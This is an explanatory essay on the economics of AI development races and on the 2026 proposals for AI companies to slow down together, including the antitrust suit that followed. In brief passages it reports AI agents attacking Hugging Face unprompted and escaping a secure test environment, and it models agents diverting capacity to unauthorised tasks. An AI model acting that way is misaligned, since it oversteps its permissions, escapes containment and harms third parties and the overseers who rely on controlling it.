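The idea that rivals in an AI race will neglect safety goes back to a 2016 article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Newer models of how the danger changes with the number of developers don't all give the same result.

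### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

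A small example shows why. Its figures and equations are not from their paper, but it gives the same pattern of results. Suppose N identical developers share a fixed pool of researchers and chips. If they all devoted everything to speed, one of them would reach AGI after two years on average. If they devoted half, it would take four years. The probability of a disaster, p, is half the share of its resources that the winner devoted to speed, so it is 50 per cent if the winner ignores safety. The winner gets $100 billion if there is no disaster. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs every developer's owners $100 billion, whoever caused it. Developers discount the future by 5 per cent a year.

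With these numbers, a developer that accepts a risk of p has a chance of p/N per year of finishing first. Let y be its rivals' combined chance per year and q the risk they accept. The developer's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, is

[(p/N)(100 − 200p) − 100qy] / (0.05 + p/N + y)

The first part of the top line is what it expects from winning, and the second is its loss if a rival wins and causes a disaster. The bottom line allows for the wait. No developer gains by changing its own p when

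(3 − 1/N)p² − (0.8 − 1/N)p − 0.05 = 0

| Developers | Share spent on speed | Average wait for AGI | Risk of disaster | Each developer's expected gain when AGI arrives | Risk if everyone's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 8.6 years | 11.6% | $77 billion | 9.0% |
| 2 | 43% | 4.7 years | 21.4% | $18 billion | 20.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.0 years | 25.0% | $0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 3.7 years | 26.8% | −$8 billion | 27.0% |
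| 6 | 57% | 3.5 years | 28.5% | −$17 billion | 28.9% |

A single developer hurries only because it would rather have the prize sooner, while a developer with a rival also fears losing it. Adding developers weakens each one's reason to be careful, since its precautions matter only if it wins. Two equally matched developers each win half the time, and six each win a sixth of the time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into similar parts: impatience, the hazard each developer imposes on others, and the contest for first place.

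### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. If there are more firms than that, they race even though they expect to lose.

The critical number in the table is three. With four developers, each has a one-in-four chance of winning but bears the whole risk of disaster, so it expects to lose about $8 billion when AGI arrives. If it quit, it would expect to lose $25 billion, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face a 25 per cent risk from the other three. Dziuda gives the same reason in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

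In this example, the critical number is 2 plus the prize divided by a developer's own loss from a disaster. If that loss were ten times the prize, the critical number would be 2.1, so as few as three developers would race towards an outcome they expected to regret.

A larger loss at least makes the developers in the example more careful, because each can reduce the risk from its own system. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, a larger loss doesn't deter anyone, because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

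Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the example, the critical number is three, and the effect depends on how developers feel about waiting. With fewer than three developers, each looks forward to AGI and puts resources into speed partly to shorten the wait. Doubling everyone's resources shortens the wait anyway, so each developer puts a larger share into safety. With more than three, each dreads AGI and holds back partly to delay it. When everyone has more resources, holding back delays AGI less, so developers hold back less. With exactly three, developers don't care when AGI arrives, and extra resources don't change the risk.

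In the table, the harm above the critical number is only 0.2 percentage points with four developers, while the benefit to a single developer is 2.6 points. If only one or two developers remained, a cap on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. According to the University of Chicago, Dziuda favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

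Firms can also gain by committing to take less risk. Suppose one of two developers commits to a risk of 15 per cent instead of 21.4. Its rival then has less to fear from AGI and less reason to hurry, so it cuts its own risk to 19.6 per cent. The committed developer's expected payoff rises from $14.6 billion to $15.0 billion, while its rival's rises to $21.7 billion. The rival gets most of the benefit without promising anything, which may explain why such commitments are rare. The paper also finds merit in a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because private developers would respond by being more cautious.

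### The price route and the safety route

In the example, a merger of two developers cuts the risk from 21.4 to 11.6 per cent without raising any prices. The risk falls to 8.8 per cent if the merged firm counts the losses of both former owners. But the merger also delays AGI by about four years, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what society stands to gain and lose.

Suppose a safe AGI would be worth $10 trillion to society, also discounted at 5 per cent a year. Going from three developers to two then raises welfare even if a disaster does no damage beyond the lost benefits, because the extra wait is only eight months. Going from two to one raises welfare only if a disaster would do more than $2.1 trillion of further damage, which the catastrophes that people fear from AI would easily exceed.

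If the single developer charges a monopoly price for its AGI, and a tenth of the benefits disappear because some people can't afford it, the threshold rises to $8.8 trillion. In Buchanan's argument, those lost sales would be the whole benefit of monopoly, but here they are only a loss, because the danger comes from building the system carelessly, which happens before the developer sets a price.

Another difference between the two routes is that the safety route works only to the extent that developers bear the harm themselves. A dye monopolist reduces pollution even if all of it falls on other people, but an AI monopolist spends on safety because a disaster would hurt its owners and destroy the prize. If a disaster fell entirely on outsiders and the winner kept its $100 billion, developers in the example would spend everything on speed, and the risk would be 50 per cent whether there were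 one developer or six.

### Changing the assumptions

The case for a merger in this example depends on four assumptions: the pool of resources is fixed, one winner takes everything, nobody else is in the race, and all developers are equally careful. The table shows the effect of relaxing them one at a time.

| Case | Risk with two developers | Risk after they merge |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21.4% | 11.6% |
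| One closes and its resources leave the industry | 21.4% | 14.5% |
| Winner gets $60 billion and loser gets $40 billion | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| A third developer with a fifth of all resources ignores safety | 34.3% | 31.9% |
| One of the two leaders believes there is no danger | 42.2% | 11.6% or 50.0% |

Losing half of the firms' combined budget matters least. The surviving firm is less careful than a merged firm with both budgets would be, but much more careful than either firm was when they competed.

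If developers share the prize, merging them no longer improves safety. When coming second is worth $40 billion, two competing developers are as safe as one. This scenario may be closer to today's AI market, where several companies sell similar models and a late release still earns money. The race to AGI could turn out differently if the first developer to reach it can use its system to extend its lead.

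A developer outside the merger does more damage here than the leakage from an ordinary cartel would suggest. With a fifth of the industry's resources, this careless developer finishes first 37 per cent of the time, because it puts no resources into safety. It also leads the merged firm, which has the other four-fifths, to accept a risk of 21 per cent instead of the 12.5 per cent it would accept without a rival. The merger still lowers the overall risk, but by 2.4 percentage points instead of almost ten.

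When leaders differ in how seriously they take the danger, the effect of a merger depends on who ends up in charge. In this example, the risk is 11.6 per cent if the more cautious leader takes control and 50 per cent if the leader who sees no danger does. If each is equally likely to take control, the average risk is about 31 per cent, which is lower than the 42 per cent risk from leaving both in the race. The merger raises the risk only if the leader who sees no danger has more than about an 80 per cent chance of taking control, which could happen if investors prefer the leader who promises faster results.

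### When two developers are the worst number

A year before the joint paper, Polborn (2025) found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that adding developers can reduce risk. The model assumes that every developer ends up with a product, and each decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but may cross an unknown danger threshold, and the least careful developer determines whether that happens. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger products are more likely to win.

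A single developer in this model has nothing to gain from taking a risk, and the risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers. In Polborn's numerical example, each developer values the prize a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and its chance of winning depends on the cube of its product's strength. The risk of catastrophe is then 6.7 per cent with two developers and 6.1 per cent with three. If strength is far more decisive (the 30th power instead of the cube), the risk with two developers is 42 per cent, even though the value of the prize is unchanged.

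With ten developers, and a chance of winning proportional to the cube of a product's strength, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 2.6 per cent. This is too low, because the formula only rules out gains from slightly looser restrictions. At 2.6 per cent, a developer that doubled its product's strength would still gain, because although the risk would also double, its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 47 per cent. The risk must be about 3.4 per cent before no developer would gain from such a large increase. Ten developers are still safer than two, but by less than the formula implies.

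Polborn's model gives a different result from the fixed-pool example because it makes a different assumption about when carelessness matters. In the fixed-pool example, only the winner's system is dangerous, so a developer among ten expects its own carelessness to matter a tenth of the time. In Polborn's model, a reckless product is dangerous whether or not it wins, so a developer bears the full extra risk however many rivals it has. A small improvement is also less likely to decide a contest among ten developers than a contest between two. In this model, a merger from three developers to two therefore raises the risk, and only a merger to one makes people safer.

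Polborn's result holds the most reckless player fixed, because that player's preferences determine the restrictions everyone chooses. A third developer who wants the prize twice as much as the first two would raise the risk from 6.7 to 11.1 per cent. Real newcomers probably do differ in how much they want the prize, which weakens the case for diversity. The model also has a second equilibrium in which nobody shows restraint, because one developer's restraint achieves nothing if a rival shows none.

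Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also drop the assumption of a single winner. Each of two firms chooses when to stop development permanently, and its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built, unless a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm continues while the percentage gain in profit from further development exceeds the risk of disaster. Suppose continuing would raise profits by 3 per cent a year if the rival were far behind, and by 8 per cent a year if the rival had kept pace, because the firm would also win back customers. A firm with no serious rival would stop when the risk reached 3 per cent a year. Two firms that could see each other stop would do so somewhere between 3 and 8 per cent. Such firms never stop at a lower risk than a monopolist would, and they stop at the same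 risk if a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same percentage whatever the firm does.

Having several developers can also help people learn what is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) notes that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments, so too few enter. But it also finds that competition can cause firms to deploy too early, even when firms maximising their joint profit would have chosen the right time.

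### Too much AI capacity

Pinter's model, in which AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work, is closer to Buchanan's argument because the gain comes from a smaller quantity. The model does not include a race, and in its basic version every firm is too small to affect the market.

In the example with one industry, owners add AI capacity until another unit costs as much as it earns them, which is 0.200 in units of household welfare. That unit benefits people as a whole by only 0.141, because everyone expanding together has three effects that each owner overlooks. First, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages the agents to divert more capacity. Second, more diversion makes a loss that hits every firm more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profit, which encourages still more diversion. Third, the loss itself does damage. A small cut in capacity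 would therefore make people as a whole better off.

The best level is about 86 per cent of what owners choose. If welfare falls about equally on either side of that level, a cut of more than 28 per cent would be worse than no cut. A monopolist who halved output, as in the dye market, would cut far too much.

The result depends on owners being unable to control their agents. If owners could prevent diversion, private and social benefits would match. The result also requires that a rise in diversion not cause too much further diversion through the risk of a common loss. If it does, a small increase in capacity helps instead of harming. If owners have to hire workers before the agents act, the wage effect disappears but the other two remain.

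With two industries, the effect of extra capacity on welfare can change sign for a different reason. In Pinter's model, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. An extra unit of software capacity adds 0.634 units of diversion and lowers welfare by 0.066. An extra unit of device capacity makes software more expensive, which reduces total diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare by 0.011. About 94 per cent of that gain comes from the change in prices, and very little from the lower risk.

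Pinter tested 27 combinations of how much the agents value diversion. Expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The exception also disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices. A monopolist who restricted all AI would cut capacity in both industries. The closest policy in the paper, an equal small charge on both, raised welfare in all 27 combinations, so the gain from restricting the right industry exceeded the harm from restricting the wrong one.

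Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve assessments. The central figures in these assessments imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and that the yearly probability of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. These figures are opinions. The more pessimistic scenarios include loss probabilities of 68 and 83 per cent.

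Concentration itself affects the result when one AI system manages capacity for many firms, as a dominant AI provider's might. Such a system weighs its clients' savings on wages, which favour diversion of capacity, against the added risk to them. If workers receive 40 per cent of income and the risk of a common loss is fixed, a single system diverts as much as many independent agents would if they valued the unauthorised task two-thirds more. Society gains nothing from the wage saving, because workers lose what firms save. On the central figures from all twelve assessments, the wage saving outweighs the added risk, so having fewer systems in control would increase both diversion and the risk of a common loss.

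## The 2026 proposals for AI companies to slow down together

AI developers could weaken a race between them by merging, or by staying separate and agreeing to go more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the second approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. The heads of three rival companies publicly supported him the same day. Within a week, four customers of these companies had sued, alleging that the exchange was an illegal agreement between competitors.

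### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

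He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
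3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. The second step requires competitors to agree, and Amodei acknowledged that the law might prevent this. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

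Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are capable enough for this research, and he believes an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

### The replies and the lawsuit

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he added that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact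 is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Parekh (2026) notes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, had dissented two days before the essay came out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join, citing liability and competition. Microsoft's position is less clear. Parekh counts its chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters, but Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, reports that neither Microsoft nor Meta publicly accepted the proposal. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

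The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, reached a federal court in California on 18 September. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and they seek an injunction and three times their losses.

The plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on what executives said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They also trace the effort to July 2026, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Vanderpool describes. The companies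 may answer that supporting the same idea does not amount to agreeing to carry it out. Altman's clearest promise was to let evaluators in, which a company can do without slowing down.

The theory of harm is that subscribers get less for their money, even if no price rises. Suppose the monthly value of a $20 subscription to its owner rises by $1 every month, and a pact halves that increase. After a year, the subscription is worth $6 a month less than it would have been, and the subscriber has lost $39 in total. Ten million subscribers would have lost $390 million, and a court could award them three times that, $1.17 billion.

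The theory leaves out everyone who isn't a subscriber. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a slowdown that cost subscribers $390 million in a year would be worth it if it cut the year's risk by one chance in 256,000. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, but only to their going ahead without an exemption.

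As of 3 October, no court had certified the subscribers as a class, according to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

### What has happened since

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord was not the slowdown Amodei had proposed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg, who had refused to join the slowdown, helped shape the accord, according to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*.

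In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The second step, shared limits on competitors' pace, was still a proposal. Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally.

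If Congress set a speed limit, companies that obeyed it wouldn't be a cartel. The economics would also change, because the limit would apply to American companies that would never have joined a cartel.

### Whether speed causes the harm

Slowing AI development reduces harm less directly than cutting dye production, which keeps waste out of the river. Both of Amodei's worries concern what happens inside AI companies, so selling fewer subscriptions would do little to address either. An agent that attacks other people's computers would be just as dangerous if it arrived a year later, unless someone used the year to fix it.

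Suppose that crossing some level of capability today would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research beforehand cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. If developers are a year away from that level, the risk will be 4 per cent when they reach it, and a second year of research would lower it to 3.2 per cent. If a catastrophe would cause $100 trillion of damage, the extra year reduces expected damage by $800 billion.

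Now suppose the companies feel less pressure once they have agreed to slow down, so they do only half as much safety research. The risk then falls by a tenth each year and is still 4.05 per cent after two years, so the delay has gained nothing.

Companies could well reduce their safety efforts in this way. The common safety standards in Amodei's second step are an agreement on effort, and Schinkel and Spiegel found that such agreements usually lead firms to make less effort. In their model, firms make an effort because customers will pay for it. Amodei describes a similar pressure from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. An agreement that set a minimum standard and left companies free to exceed it would preserve this competition.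 If companies came to treat the minimum as all they need to do, they would be closer to the German carmakers who colluded not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this kind of competition achieves enough even when it works. Anthropic believes it has the most influence over other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead, so it races to stay there, which speeds up its rivals. If the industry's best practices are still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, that influence does not justify the faster race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one.

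Delay would also postpone the benefits he hopes for from AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually save a million lives a year, and each is worth $1 million, a year's delay costs $1 trillion, which is more than the $800 billion gain from safer systems. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, which comes to $8,000 trillion at the same value per life, the extra year of research is worth $64 trillion. So people who agree about how fast AI is advancing can disagree about whether to slow it down because they have different disasters in mind.

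### How much outsiders would undo

When an ordinary cartel cuts output and the price rises, outsiders offset part of the cut, depending on how much they expand production. An agreement to slow AI development can fail even if outsiders don't speed up. If the danger comes from the most capable system, the fastest developer determines when it arrives, so one outsider that keeps its existing pace can make everyone else's restraint useless.

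Suppose that the members of a pact would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months at their current speed, but agree to halve their speed and so would take 48. An outsider who is six months behind and doesn't slow down would overtake them after a year and reach that level in 30 months. The pact would then delay it by 6 months instead of 24. The table shows how the delay depends on the members' lead and on how fast the outsider can go once the members have slowed down.

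| Outsider's speed after the pact | Delay if members lead by 3 months | Delay if members lead by 6 months | Delay if members lead by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Half | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

If an outsider continues at full speed, the pact can delay progress by no more than the members' lead over that outsider. A pact lasting years would therefore need outsiders to slow down when the members do.

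Some followers might slow down too if the leading developers did. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out how little it costs followers to catch up with the leaders. Low-cost imitation usually hurts a cartel, but it helps here if followers progress mainly by copying. MiniMax, which used millions of exchanges with Claude to train its own models, could not have learned from a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet built. A follower that mostly copies can catch up with the leaders, but it has to do its own research to pass them. Members of the cartel would lose much of their commercial lead, but the date of the first dangerous system might hardly change.

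Meta is a different kind of outsider because it is large enough to do its own research. In the fixed-pool race example, a single careless developer with a fifth of the industry's resources removed about three-quarters of the safety benefit of a merger. If Meta, or any developer of similar size, stayed out and continued development at full speed, the delay would be closer to the one in the top row of the table.

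The number of developers that could stay outside a pact has also grown quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. This count is weak evidence of how many could take the lead, but the members of a pact have to worry about every outsider that might.

Chinese developers are the hardest to include. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. At a conference in Malaysia, a reporter for Fortune (2025) found businesses outside the United States and Europe moving towards these models. Customers with a good free alternative will not wait for a delayed American one, so members could lose sales quickly even if the Chinese developers never overtook them.

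Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He wants it to keep its export controls on advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety, and Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills with that aim. In the table, such controls move China's developers from the top row towards the bottom one. Mowshowitz agrees that America's advantage is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions. But a cartel that cared only about profit would also want the government to cut off its foreign competitors' supplies, so support for export controls doesn't show whether a company cares more about safety or profit.

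### Checking and punishing

Amodei describes the embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. In cartel theory, faster detection makes an agreement much easier to sustain, and an evaluator with an employee's access should notice an unannounced training run within weeks. The evaluators would find it harder to verify a limit on the rate of progress itself because, besides counting chips, they would need to judge how much of the research AI systems were doing and how much faster that made it.

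He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) rejects the idea that the industry can police itself, and his short summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects to the comparison with banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can severely penalize a bank that ignores them. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. If breaking the limit is worth $5 billion to a company, and evaluators would catch it half the time, only a penalty of more than $10 billion would deter it. Bad publicity might cost the company that much, but nobody can rely on it.

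Members of an ordinary cartel punish a cheat by going back to competition, which lowers the price of a product such as dye. AI companies could do the same, but it would be a strange way to enforce a safety agreement because it would bring back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. This is a good reason for governments to punish cheats instead, and Amodei did call on governments from the start to require other companies to admit evaluators.

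Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that such a cartel will form. Zuckerberg wants no part in it, and she thinks cutthroat competition comes too naturally to technology executives. The theory of repeated competition gives her view some support. In the dye market, an agreement between four equal firms (the number of companies in the lawsuit) holds only if each values a dollar of next year's profit at 61 cents or more today. Suppose AI companies would normally value it at 95 cents, but in any given year one of them might win the race outright and end the competition. If the chance of that is more than about 36 per cent a year, the agreement breaks down because too little future profit is left to protect.

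Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also calls coordination on safety "a very hard problem" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). But AI executives have a motive that dye makers and oil exporters lack, since a catastrophe might kill them too. Their companies can also pause without an agreement, at least for a while. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. A company has good reason to pause when its own system misbehaves, whatever its rivals do, but pausing is much harder when its own systems seem to be under control and the danger comes from the industry as a whole.

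### Who would keep the money

An agreement to slow down could be profitable even if it didn't change prices. Suppose each new generation of models costs a company $10 billion to develop, and companies agree to release one every 18 months instead of every 12. Each company would save $3.3 billion a year. Because the saving doesn't lower the cost of serving one more customer, price competition wouldn't necessarily force companies to pass it on. Customers would also wait longer for better models.

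The terms would also determine which companies gained. If every company halves its speed, a three-month lead becomes a six-month lead, because rivals need twice as long to match the leader's best model. A ceiling on capability would shrink the lead, since rivals would catch up while the leader waited at the ceiling. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this to reassure them, but members of a cartel would want the same assurance.

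Karpf's criticism is most persuasive here. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's account, Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November. Karpf allows that Amodei may be sincere, and agrees with him that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but argues that no company's moral concerns can be relied on to match its interests. The writer Cory Doctorow has also raised the problem of self-interest.

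Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, also denies that the industry's change of heart is self-interested. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

The dye monopolist chooses its output out of self-interest, so that output is best for society only by coincidence. The same would be true if AI companies set their own limit on the pace of development. They might slow down just enough to save on research and protect their lead, and far less than the danger requires.

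If Congress set the limit instead of the companies, they would still keep the savings, just as the dye works keep the $1,500 when the government gives out quotas for free. A tax on training could both slow development and raise public revenue. In his second essay, Amodei asks for rules rather than a tax, but he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the rules.

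### Agreements that are not cartels

People use the term "AI cartel" for agreements that would have very different effects. Two companies that share their models' safety test results, for example, still compete on everything they sell.

| What the companies agree on | What customers lose | How it might reduce the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Little or nothing | Each company learns from the others' failures |
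| Testing models jointly | Some time before release | Testers find dangers that one company would miss |
| Minimum safety standards | Some time, and perhaps higher prices | The least careful company has to take more care |
| Pace of development | Better models come later | Researchers get more time, unless an outsider takes the lead |
| Prices or customers | Higher prices and less choice | Hardly at all |

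Only the proposal in the last row works the way Buchanan's monopoly does, and it has the weakest connection with catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to raise prices might still begin with one of the other proposals, since regular safety meetings would give executives a chance to discuss prices. That is a reason to keep records and have officials attend, rather than to stop companies from telling one another about dangerous discoveries.

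The case for the first two rows is fairly strong. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from working together even when doing so would clearly do good. A limit on pace is harder to defend because it restricts what customers are paying for, and under Hammer's four requirements a court would ask whether evaluators and joint testing could achieve a similar gain with less restriction.

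The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' answers about how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it quotes the experts anonymously and doesn't say how many replied, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a poll. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption. Many would welcome government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

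One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another admitted that some useful cooperation might not happen without an exemption, but thought a standard-setting body could handle it under existing law. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public. At least one disagreed with the majority and thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance to keep it from spreading.

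The reply most relevant to second-best arguments came from an expert who objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The expert argued that courts and agencies have neither the authority nor the knowledge to do it, and that the Supreme Court may have ruled it out when it rejected the engineers' defence of their ban on competitive bidding. The expert also argued that accepting safety as an excuse would lead to accepting other social aims as well. Hammer's proposal depends on courts doing this weighing. The expert instead wanted guidance from the agencies, and preferred it to an exemption from Congress because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw once it is out of date.

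Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too see a place for properly structured safety talks. The evidence for bad faith is thin, since Amodei openly asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. But even a narrow waiver would be difficult to draft, because companies can hardly discuss how fast it is safe to go without revealing how fast they plan to go, which would be valuable information for a competitor.

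The government also has more direct ways to slow AI down. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Those measures didn't require competitors to agree, but they affected products on sale and not the research behind them.

An American waiver would have no force in Europe, and Constantin points out that the companies have nobody there to ask for one. The European Commission could investigate an agreement between AI companies that sell in Europe, as it did with the carmakers, even if the US government had approved it.
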